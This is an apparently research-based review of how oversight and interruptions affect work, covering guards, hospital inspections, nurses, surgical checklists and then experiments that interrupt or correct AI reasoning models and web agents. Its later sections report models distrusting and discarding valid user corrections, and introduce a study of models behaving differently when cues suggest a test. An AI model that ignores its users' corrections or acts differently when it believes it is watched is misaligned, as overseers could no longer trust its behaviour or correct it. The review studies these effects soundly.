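An extra component can cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan's example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine fails on 10% of flights and any one engine can keep the aircraft in the air. A plane with one engine crashes on 10% of flights and a plane with two on 8.2%. With three engines the figure rises to 11.5%, because the added risk of a failure that destroys the other engines outweighs the benefit of another spare. Similarly, an extra guard at a nuclear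 site could secretly work for the attackers.

People also do less when they think somebody else will do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. This can affect guards and nurses but not engine parts, because only people know that they have a backup. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design specialist Don Norman (2004) cites a spacecraft fault that more than 100 reviewers missed. He suspects they missed it partly because there were so many of them. It is equally possible that they all worked from the same misleading drawings, and a single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

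People may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Sagan argues that NASA officials agreed to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather because they trusted a backup seal, but the cold could weaken both the primary seal and the backup.

How much these effects matter depends on numbers that Sagan assumed. In his model of shirking, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each further guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. If only one guard needs to succeed, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, assumed instead that each further guard lowers everyone's chance by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. If the reduction is only 5%, more guards bring protection close to 100%.

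Bunn also points out that having more guards can make them more effective. Guards are more likely to stay and fight if they expect to win. A larger force can also post people in pairs, so that a traitor is never alone. He found no public data on which effects are stronger and proposed using mock attacks to measure them.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the shared failures worse, while added risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show which mechanisms can produce this effect under its assumptions, but it can't replace the missing data. Sagan's argument is a sound reason to check whether another overseer helps, but it isn't evidence that fewer overseers are usually safer.

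### Conditions that separate the results

The results from the logging devices suggest that oversight has to cover the main ways of causing harm, or at least the ones workers will turn to when the overseer blocks another. The inspections in California and the hospital visits are consistent with this, since inspectors can look at many parts of the work. Hospital deaths fell even though the effect didn't seem tied to anything the inspectors specifically examined, perhaps because staff couldn't predict where they would look. But broad coverage isn't enough, since body cameras record almost everything that happens in an encounter and made no measurable difference.

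For monitoring to change behaviour, workers must also expect somebody to notice a fault and act on it. Hospitals can lose their accreditation after a bad inspection, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*, whereas probably nobody watches most body-camera footage. Serious penalties are not always necessary, because a student with a clipboard was enough to change behaviour in the German hospital. Penalties also don't guarantee safety, since stricter enforcement made truck drivers comply more with the limit on hours but didn't reduce crashes.

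Whether the benefit of oversight lasts seems to depend on what the worker has to do afterwards. If an employer fits a guard to a saw because of an inspection, the guard stays there after the inspector leaves, while a nurse has to decide to clean her hands again dozens of times a shift. This could explain why injuries fell after the California inspections but hand cleaning dropped as soon as the observer left. The hospital visits are more like hand hygiene, because the reduction in deaths seems to have been brief. But the California study did not identify which changes prevented the injuries, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

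To be useful, a second person has to add something the first lacks. Outside inspectors generally do, but double-checkers who already know the first person's answer do not. The hand-hygiene auditors are an exception, since they changed what staff did without telling them anything new. Independence therefore matters most when the overseer's job is to find mistakes, and less when the overseer's presence is meant to make people try harder.

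These conditions fit the studies partly because they were drawn from them, and with so few cases other explanations would fit too. New experiments could test the conditions. If coverage is the problem with the logging devices, adding a reliable check on speed should reduce crashes. If independence is the problem with double-checks, and hospitals randomly assign nurses to independent or primed checks, errors should fall only with the independent ones. A police force could tell a random half of its officers that supervisors will review a fixed share of their recordings, then see whether those officers use less force.

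## Studies of interrupted people

When a hospital requires a second nurse to check a dose, the check interrupts her own work. Any errors she makes when she returns to it won't appear in a count of the first nurse's errors. Approval requests, inspections and corrections can all cause similar uncounted harm. Experiments on interruption usually measure its effects as lost time or extra errors, and occasionally as lower quality in the finished work.

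### How people lose their place

Kurt Lewin thought that an intention creates a tension that keeps an unfinished task in mind. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued instead, in *Memory for goals*, that people remember a goal, or intention, the same way they remember anything else, and that it fades when they stop using it.

In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active at that moment. Old goals fade gradually, so a new goal has to be stronger than the clutter they leave behind. Activation also fluctuates at random, which means that a goal only slightly stronger than its rivals will sometimes lose to one of them. Without help from the surroundings, a goal's activation is

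ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since she formed it.

Suppose an accountant starts adding up a column and thinks of that goal eight times in the first four seconds. The goal's activation is then ln(8/2), or about 1.4. By the end of a 12-second phone call, it has fallen to ln(8/4), or about 0.7. If she also thought of the call's purpose eight times, all near the start of the call, that goal's activation is now ln(8/√12), or about 0.8, so it is still slightly more active in her memory than adding up the column.

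She can prevent this by preparing. If she repeats her place to herself four more times before answering, the column's activation at the end of the call is ln(12/4), or 1.1, ignoring the time the repetition takes. A cue, such as a pencil mark beside the last figure she added, also raises activation. The cue must be there when she stops, so that she can associate it with the goal, and again when she returns, so the mark won't help if a colleague tidies the papers away during the call.

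Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people repeatedly set one goal aside to work on another. This is only indirect evidence about outside interruptions, because the players choose when to switch. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to remembering to do something later. The model describes human forgetting, so the effects of interrupting AI systems need to be tested separately.

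Researchers usually measure how disruptive an interruption is by the resumption lag, the delay between the end of the interruption and the person's first action on the original task. This leaves out the time lost after that first action. In *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2007), which draws on over 13,000 interruptions, people kept getting faster over their first ten responses, or about 15 seconds. A long lag can be useful. Brumby and colleagues found that people who took longer to resume made fewer errors, and that briefly locking the screen after an interruption reduced errors.

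### Interruptions of a few seconds

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They taught 300 students a repeating cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At each step, students chose between two answers about characters on a screen, such as underlined or italic for U and red or yellow for R. The students could all spell the word, so anyone who did the wrong step had probably lost their place rather than forgotten the order.

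About every six steps, the computer replaced the task with a few characters to type. The student then had to continue from where she had stopped.

| | Four characters to type | Two characters to type |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wrong step on the first response afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong step on later responses | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions tripled the error rate and the shorter ones doubled it, but only on the first response after an interruption. Errors were rare without interruptions, so the increase was about one additional error for every 25 longer interruptions or 43 shorter ones.

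When students chose the right step after an interruption, they answered as accurately as usual, which counts against the idea that interruptions reduce attention in general. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip the next one. The consequences of such errors depend on the job. A nurse who repeats a step might only check a label twice, or might give a patient a second dose. A pilot who resumes a cockpit checklist at the wrong item may miss something essential.

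The shorter interruptions took about as long as an ordinary step, so memory fading over time can't explain the errors by itself. Altmann and colleagues suggest that even a brief shift of attention cuts off the activation that normally spreads from one step to the next.

The shorter interruptions also caused no measurable delay, so a manager who only timed the work would have missed the doubling of errors. Most earlier experiments had found longer delays but no additional errors. Altmann and colleagues think the displays in many of those experiments gave people enough information to reconstruct what they had been doing. If so, people who can see a record of completed steps might lose a little time instead of making an error.

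### Essays written with interruptions

In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?* (2014), Foroughi, Werner and colleagues measured the quality of finished work directly. They had 54 students each outline and write three essays, with 12 minutes for each stage. They interrupted the students while they outlined one essay and while they wrote another, and left them alone for the third.

Foroughi explains in *Focus! Distractions Kill Both Time and Quality* that researchers interrupted students three times during some essays, for 60 seconds each time, to have them solve unrelated problems, and gave them back the lost time. Two graders scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing which ones had been interrupted. McPherson gives the average scores in *Interruptions impact the quality of creative work*.

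| | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 3.71 | 315 |
| Interruptions during outlining | 3.13 | 307 |
| Interruptions during writing | 3.06 | 282 |

Interruptions during writing shortened the essays by about 10%, which could partly explain the lower scores if graders preferred longer essays. But interruptions during outlining lowered scores almost as much without significantly changing the length. Those interruptions may have left flaws in the plan that students didn't fix while writing.

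In a second experiment, students had up to 20 minutes to write. They all finished early, and interruptions still lowered the score by about half a point, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the drop.

Foroughi reports that nobody in either experiment scored higher with interruptions, while 96% scored lower and 4% scored the same. This is surprisingly uniform for essay grades, which usually vary with the topic and the grader. The students knew when they had been interrupted, and some may have put less effort into those essays.

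Other evidence on complex work is mixed. Gareau and Sebrechts (2019), in *Multi-Tasking While Reading Impedes Writing Quality but Not Comprehension*, found that interruptions during writing affected how long an essay took but not its quality. People interrupted while reading the source material wrote worse essays. Earlier research had suggested that readers remember a text just as well after interruptions. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, point out that understanding a text also requires connecting its parts, which a recall test can miss.

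Medical diagnosis also requires people to combine information, but the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no clear harm. In the third, average accuracy was 0.42 with interruptions and 0.37 without. Each group had only about 15 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the result makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely, at least on those cases.

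### Faster emails and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interruptions made people work faster. Its 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails after a holiday. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent a message about every two minutes, and the participant had to respond immediately.

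Without interruptions, a set took an average of 22.8 minutes. With interruptions, it took 20.3 or 20.6 minutes, depending on the subject of the supervisor's questions. These times exclude the interruptions, so the whole session was not necessarily shorter. Interrupted people also wrote emails that were 4% to 7% shorter, which could account for roughly half of the time saving of about 10%.

Mark and colleagues found no difference in quality, but they measured it by counting typing errors and polite phrases. An email could score well on both and still give an incomplete answer. The essay experiment is therefore better evidence about quality, though for a different kind of work. Each email took about two minutes and was mostly unrelated to the one before it, while an essay writer has to keep an argument in mind for much longer.

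After only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, people reported more frustration and effort, and their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions over a longer period or become more stressed.

### Length, warning, timing and relevance

According to the memory-for-goals model, longer interruptions are more disruptive because the original goal has more time to fade from memory. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were carrying out a planned series of moves in a puzzle, and found that they took longer to resume after longer or more complex interruptions. A difficult question from an overseer may therefore be more disruptive than a simple yes-or-no question, even if both take the same time to answer.

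Trafton (2003) warned some participants eight seconds before an interruption, like the time between a phone ringing and the start of the conversation. They prepared more and resumed faster than participants who had no warning. But the participants without a warning got faster with practice, so a single session may overstate the delay caused by interruptions that people experience every day.

Timing matters because someone who has just finished part of a task has less to remember. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that interruptions at such breaks annoyed and frustrated people less. The UNRAVEL experiments are consistent with a small benefit from good timing. Errors increased least when the next step was U, the start of the word, though students also slowed down most there. An overseer can wait for a break to ask for a progress report, but not to stop a worker who is reaching into a moving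 machine.

In the email experiment, questions about human resources, the topic of the emails, had similar effects on speed, errors and stress to questions about hot dogs for a company party. This didn't confirm what office workers had reported in an earlier field study by Mark and colleagues, that interruptions about their current task helped them. The experiment shows that a shared topic doesn't make an interruption harmless. Neither kind of question gave people information they needed for the emails, so the experiment can't show what happens when a colleague interrupts to point out a mistake.

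### Nurses giving medicines

Interruptions are also associated with poorer performance outside the laboratory. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Cognition in Clinical and Community Samples*, people took short tests during their daily lives and reported interruptions in about a quarter of sessions. They did worse on tests of working memory and sustained attention when interrupted, but not on a test of simple choices. The places where people get interrupted may also be noisy or stressful, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole difference.

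The same difficulty affects research on nurses. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity* (2010), a study led by Johanna Westbrook, covered 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they gave 4,271 doses to 720 patients. Observers recorded interruptions and failures to follow procedure, such as not checking a patient's identity. The researchers compared the doses given with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

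Nurses were interrupted at least once during 53% of doses. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four.

The unadjusted figures are less clear. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of doses without interruptions and 25.0% of all doses, which means about 24.7% of doses with interruptions. The rate was much higher, 38.9%, for doses with three interruptions, but there were only about 175 of these. Some of the association could come from the difficulty of the dose, because a complicated dose takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for interruptions and more opportunities for error.

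*Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned four of eight wards in an Adelaide hospital to a programme for protecting nurses from interruptions while they gave medicines. The programme included special vests for the nurses, reminders, education for staff and patients, and ways of diverting people who wanted to interrupt.

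On the wards with the programme, interruptions unrelated to the medicine fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses. The adjusted reduction relative to the other wards was 15 per 100 doses. Nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of those who answered a survey supported making the programme hospital policy.

The trial measured interruptions but not medication errors. If each interruption increases clinical errors by 12.7%, preventing 15 interruptions per 100 doses would reduce errors by only about 2%. With errors in a quarter of doses, the programme would prevent roughly one error per 200 doses. Patient Safety Learning's *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions* advises comparing the likely effect on errors with the programme's cost and acceptability, and with the alternatives.

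The programme could also cause harm by discouraging useful interruptions. About one in eight interruptions before the trial concerned the medicine the nurse was giving, and a vest might discourage a patient from mentioning an allergy.

*Are interventions to reduce interruptions and errors during medication administration effective?* (Raban and Westbrook, 2014) found weak evidence that these interventions reduce interruptions and very limited evidence that they reduce errors. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021) lists 11 studies in which interruptions fell and five in which medication errors fell. Only two of those studies were randomized, and one of them found no significant change in interruptions or errors.

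### Surgical checklists as planned pauses

Some pauses are meant to improve the work. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, for example, and later check that no sponge is missing. The team expects these pauses, which come at natural breaks and concern the operation itself, so they should disrupt the work less than a phone call during an incision.

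*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals. The province had pressed its hospitals to use checklists by requiring them to report how often they did.

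| | Eight hospitals, before and after | Ontario, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients, and neither change was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect reductions like those at the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. Its confidence intervals allow for reductions of up to about 20% in deaths and 10% in complications.

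Differences between rich and poor hospitals explain only part of the gap. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the fall in deaths was clearer at the lower-income sites, but complications also fell at the high-income sites, from 10.3% to 7.1%. The Ontario study used administrative records, which probably missed some complications. If the records missed the same share before and after, the percentage reduction would not change.

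The earlier study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the result. The hospitals had also volunteered, and their staff knew researchers were studying them. Even so, the checklist probably changed some of what surgical teams did. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked, such as timely antibiotics, rose from 34% to 57%.

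The way hospitals introduced the checklist could explain much of the disagreement. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and help from the researchers. Ontario hospitals reported nearly universal use, but their reports can't show whether teams stopped and talked. In a commentary published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Without direct observation of the operating rooms, this is a guess, but it is plausible because the nurses who double-checked medicines also followed the rule while seldom checking independently.

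*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes a later trial in Norway that supports the view that the checklist can work. The researchers introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been due to chance. The departments also received training in how to use the checklist, so the trial can't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the training.

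## Experiments that interrupt or redirect AI models at work

Researchers have found that interrupting large language models can make their answers much worse. How much worse depends largely on the interrupting request and its timing. An accountant who takes a phone call can forget where she was in a column of figures, but a model shouldn't have that problem during a short task, because it generates each new word from all the text so far, including what it wrote before the interruption.

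### Cutting into a reasoning trace

Researchers usually test a model by giving it a fixed problem and waiting for the answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, broke in while models were still reasoning. They first let each model solve a problem undisturbed and recorded the length of its reasoning trace. They then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted a message and had the model continue from there. Their main measure is

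A(X) = probability of a correct final answer after a given message at cut point X

where X is a share of the full trace. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems when left alone and 50 when somebody stops it at the 30% mark, A(0.3) is 0.5 and the stop has cost 30 percentage points.

The main tests used three models that anyone can download and run: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems included school arithmetic, harder textbook mathematics, programming, and questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on an average programming problem, long enough for a user to want to step in.

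### Orders to stop

A hard stop ends the model's reasoning, and the model then has to answer. In one version, Wu and colleagues only closed the reasoning trace. In a stricter version, they also wrote the start of the answer, such as the box that holds a mathematical result, so the model had to fill it in.

The models generally gave better answers the later they were stopped, so even unfinished reasoning was useful. Magistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better on programming problems when stopped late than when left to finish. The researchers also grouped the AIME problems by how long each model needed when uninterrupted. For the three main models, stopping early made almost no difference on the problems they solved fastest and did little harm on the longest ones, which they usually got wrong anyway. Most of the loss came from the problems in between.

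After being stopped, the models often kept reasoning inside the final answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, an early stop could make the answer up to ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, much of the leaked reasoning appeared as comments in the code. A very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. When forced to give a person's age at once, it wrote 12, then worked through the problem and wrote 24.

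A user who sets a time limit by closing the reasoning trace may therefore save much less time than expected. She can halt the program completely, but then she gets no answer. Leakage also affects published comparisons of accuracy with reasoning length, which make short reasoning look more efficient than it is if they don't count the words in the answer.

### Stopping once an answer has settled

These stops came at fixed points, whether or not the model was close to an answer. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, instead used the model's unfinished reasoning to decide when to stop it. They added a small component to the model Qwen3.5-4B. This component periodically reads the reasoning so far and estimates the probability of each possible answer to a multiple-choice question. When one answer's probability is high enough, the system returns that answer and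 ends the reasoning.

Stopping the reasoning early cut the average time on 768 questions from 7.52 to 4.96 seconds (34%), while the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The system stopped early on 369 questions. In each case, its reasoning up to that point was identical to the start of an uninterrupted run, so the comparison isolates the effect of stopping. The early answer was wrong on 25 of those questions, and the model would still have been wrong on 23 of them if it had continued.

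A well-timed stop can evidently do very little harm. But Zheng and Chen tested only one small model on multiple-choice questions, and their system stopped the model only when it seemed ready. Someone who interrupts because a meeting is starting can't wait for that moment. Their measure also shows how strongly the model favours one answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

### Requests to hurry

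Wu and colleagues also tested a softer interruption, which asked for an answer as soon as possible but let the model keep reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually shortened their work, while Magistral hardly changed. When the request came near the end, some models used more words responding to it than they would have needed to finish.

Hurrying the models did little harm on easy problems, but it reduced accuracy by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems, mostly because models stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this panic and define it as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space for text. They attribute over 90% of the new errors to panic in one passage and up to 80% of the lost performance in another, so the exact share is unclear.

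Panic was most common when the request came early. GPT-OSS-20B's panic rate on AIME was 30.5% when the request came at the 30% mark and 4.6% when it came at the 90% mark. On programming problems, the rates were 8.3% and 4.9%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the 20B version, at 52.8% compared with 30.7%.

In one of the paper's examples, the model would have needed only a little more time. The problem was to find the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won something. GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1 in 115. It was checking the figure of 115 when the request arrived. It then wrote out the right fraction, simplified it wrongly and answered 1 in 105.

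The word "panic" may make the behaviour sound stranger than it is. The inserted message contained a promise to deliver the solution "without delay", and a model that stops at once is following it. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore result from compliance, and a request to finish within a minute might reduce accuracy less. The researchers did not compare different degrees of urgency.

### Corrections that arrive late

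For the third test, Wu and colleagues changed the facts of each problem so that its answer changed, then restored the original facts in a correction sent partway through. A model could get the right answer only by using the correction.

One arithmetic problem concerns a school escape room. In the altered version, 12 students from each of four grades will try it, six at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. The model reasons that 48 students make eight groups, which need 360 minutes. Just before the model answers, the user writes that there are only 10 students per grade and that eight can go in at once.

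| What the model does with the correction | Groups | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 360 minutes |
| Changes only the number of students | 40 ÷ 6, rounded up to 7 | 315 minutes |
| Changes only the size of the groups | 48 ÷ 8 = 6 | 270 minutes |
| Uses all of it | 40 ÷ 8 = 5 | 225 minutes |

The arithmetic is easy at every step, so a model that answers 360 has failed to use the correction. A user who doesn't redo the sum would find the first three answers equally plausible.

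Accuracy fell by up to 60% after corrections, with the largest drops after late ones. In many failed runs, the model questioned the correction in its reasoning and then went back to the original facts, even though its instructions had told it to expect updates from the user. In a programming problem about a jury, for example, a correction changed the range of scores from 0 to y to 1 to y. The model repeated both versions and kept changing which one it treated as correct. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, though the model is doubting the user's message. They link it to about 80% of the errors that followed corrections at the 30% mark.

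That figure comes from another AI model, which read the failed runs and agreed with the researchers' labels in 88% of 50 cases. Because that model read only failures, the figure doesn't show how often a model expressed the same doubts but answered correctly. GPT-OSS-20B, however, rarely expressed such doubts, and they were more common in mathematics than in programming.

Each correction restored a published problem, so a model might have remembered the published answer. Wu and colleagues ruled this out by giving models the altered problems without any correction and finding that they almost never produced the original answers.

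Interruptions annoy people less at a natural break, but when the researchers moved hard stops and corrections to the ends of paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's results on mathematics barely changed. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the amount of outdated reasoning already written, rather than from breaking off mid-thought.

### Getting a model to accept a correction

As a remedy, the researchers added a few sentences around the correction in the model's own voice, stating that the update came from the user and that the reasoning now had to take it into account. This eliminated the problem on school arithmetic and textbook mathematics and reduced it on AIME. Programming remained difficult, especially for Qwen3. A paraphrase worked about equally well, so the remedy doesn't depend on specific wording. The remedy's success also supports the claim that distrust of the correction caused many of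 the errors.

Correcting a model partway through a problem can require much less reasoning than starting again. With the added sentences, GPT-OSS solved programming problems about as accurately no matter when the correction came, and its reasoning never exceeded 110% of the undisturbed length. Starting again at the 90% mark would bring the total reasoning to about 190% of that length. A restart may still be worthwhile for AIME problems, because accuracy after a correction stayed below that of an undisturbed run.

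The remedy could lead a model to accept mistaken corrections, a risk these tests couldn't reveal because every correction in the experiment was true. The added text tells the model that it has verified the correction, although nobody has. Users also challenge answers that are right. If users object to 100 answers and are right about 60 of them, a model that always gives in ends up with 60 correct answers, and one that never gives in ends up with 40. A model that accepts 90% of the valid objections and rejects 80% of the mistaken ones ends up with 86. A test that contains only valid corrections would give the highest score to the model that always gives in.

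It is hard to tell how far these results apply to the strongest commercial models, because their developers don't let outsiders edit a reasoning trace while the model is producing it. Wu and colleagues tried to approximate this with GPT-5.4-Mini by turning off its internal reasoning and having it write its working into the answer. All three failures appeared, but the researchers warn that this setup makes the model much weaker than usual. Their tests also used a single interruption at a time and no tools, so they don't cover agents that have already done something they can't undo by revising their reasoning, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

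### Web agents whose users change their minds

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents carrying out 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones, including a forum, a shop and a map. The user's first request lacked a detail, contained a mistake or included an unnecessary condition. A later message added the detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the condition, usually after 60% of the steps the agent would have taken without the interruption.

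The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent met the final goal, calculated from the paper's counts. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message.

| Model | Detail added | Mistake revised | Condition withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
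| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six agents made some use of the messages, and most of the successes came within about ten actions. But the table doesn't show how much the interruptions harmed the agents' work, because the paper doesn't compare these agents with ones that had the complete, correct request from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 may have failed nearly half the tasks because it handled the changes badly or because the tasks were hard.

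In one failed run, an agent mishandled a change to the user's request. The user had asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university in Pittsburgh, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a different place in the city. The agent had already entered a starting point on the map and didn't change it, so it reported a comparison for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the starting point and calculated both routes again. When a request changes, an agent has to correct what it has already done on the website as well as its plan.

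Added details had little effect on the number of actions but made most agents write more. Claude Haiku 4.5's output grew by 44% on average, and grew most on tasks it failed both with and without the message. Monitoring only the number of clicks would miss most of this extra work.

The evidence on timing is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when the message came 80% of the way through the task (57%) than when it came 20% of the way through (47%), the opposite of the pattern in Wu and colleagues' mathematics problems. This may be because a half-finished web task can leave useful pages open, while half-finished reasoning from wrong facts may have to be thrown away. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late messages. However, they report the same results for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for DeepSeek-V3.1 on every website when the message came at 40%, 60% or 80%,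 and the same results for Qwen3 as for Mistral Large 3 at 80%. Some of these figures are almost certainly copying errors.

In a further test, the first request contained several faults and users sent up to three messages to fix them. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied information that the task required, so these gains don't show that interruptions themselves help agents. After three messages the agent had all the information it needed, but it still succeeded less often than the 52% to 55% it reached when a single message completed the request. Repeated changes may be harder to incorporate, though the first requests were also further from the real goal. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell slightly with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%.

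These six models date from 2025, so newer agents probably succeed more often. The size of the remaining gap between interrupted and uninterrupted agents is unknown for both old and new models.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Many users redirect a model without interrupting it, by reading its reply and then mentioning a requirement they had left out. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

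In one of their problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He needs five hours to have 60, because he gains only 12 an hour. If a model is told about the melting last, it may already have answered three hours and then has to change its answer.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their usual performance, so splitting the instructions had removed little information. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did no better than the rest. Even two messages lowered performance in the two models that the researchers tested with different numbers of pieces.

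The models lost some ability, but their consistency fell more. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. A user who gets a poor result may have had an unlucky conversation, and a developer who tries the same conversation once may never see the problem.

Models often answered before they had all the facts and then relied too heavily on those early answers. Restating the whole request at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions, 59% when the instructions came in pieces over several messages, and 77% when a full restatement followed the pieces. It scored 91% when all the pieces came in a single opening message. A user whose conversation has become long and muddled may therefore do better to start a new one with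 the full request.

Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly in the best of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison and measured the loss on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna also loses an average of 5.4 points of accuracy over several messages when it can look up documents.

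Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies are part of the cause. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming. Old replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting them all is a poor general remedy.

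In tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Regenerating the answers without changing any replies would have shown how many failures become successes by chance.

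Training may work better than editing the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to hold back its answer in the early messages, then answer at the end as if it had received everything at once. The method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 44.7% to 71.7% when instructions came in pieces. The simulated conversations always included all the necessary facts by the end, so a model that has learned to wait for missing details could do worse with a real user who never supplies them.

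## Experiments on AI models that are observed or trained on human approval

An overseer can affect a language model's work without interrupting it. A model may act differently when something in the conversation suggests a test, much as hospital staff clean their hands more often when an auditor is in sight. Developers also train models on overseers' judgments of the models' answers, which changes what a model produces even when nobody is checking. Hiding every sign of a test would remove the first effect but not the second.

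### Turning test awareness up and down

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed test awareness directly. They use "aware" loosely to describe what a model's output suggests, and don't claim that models are aware in the human sense.

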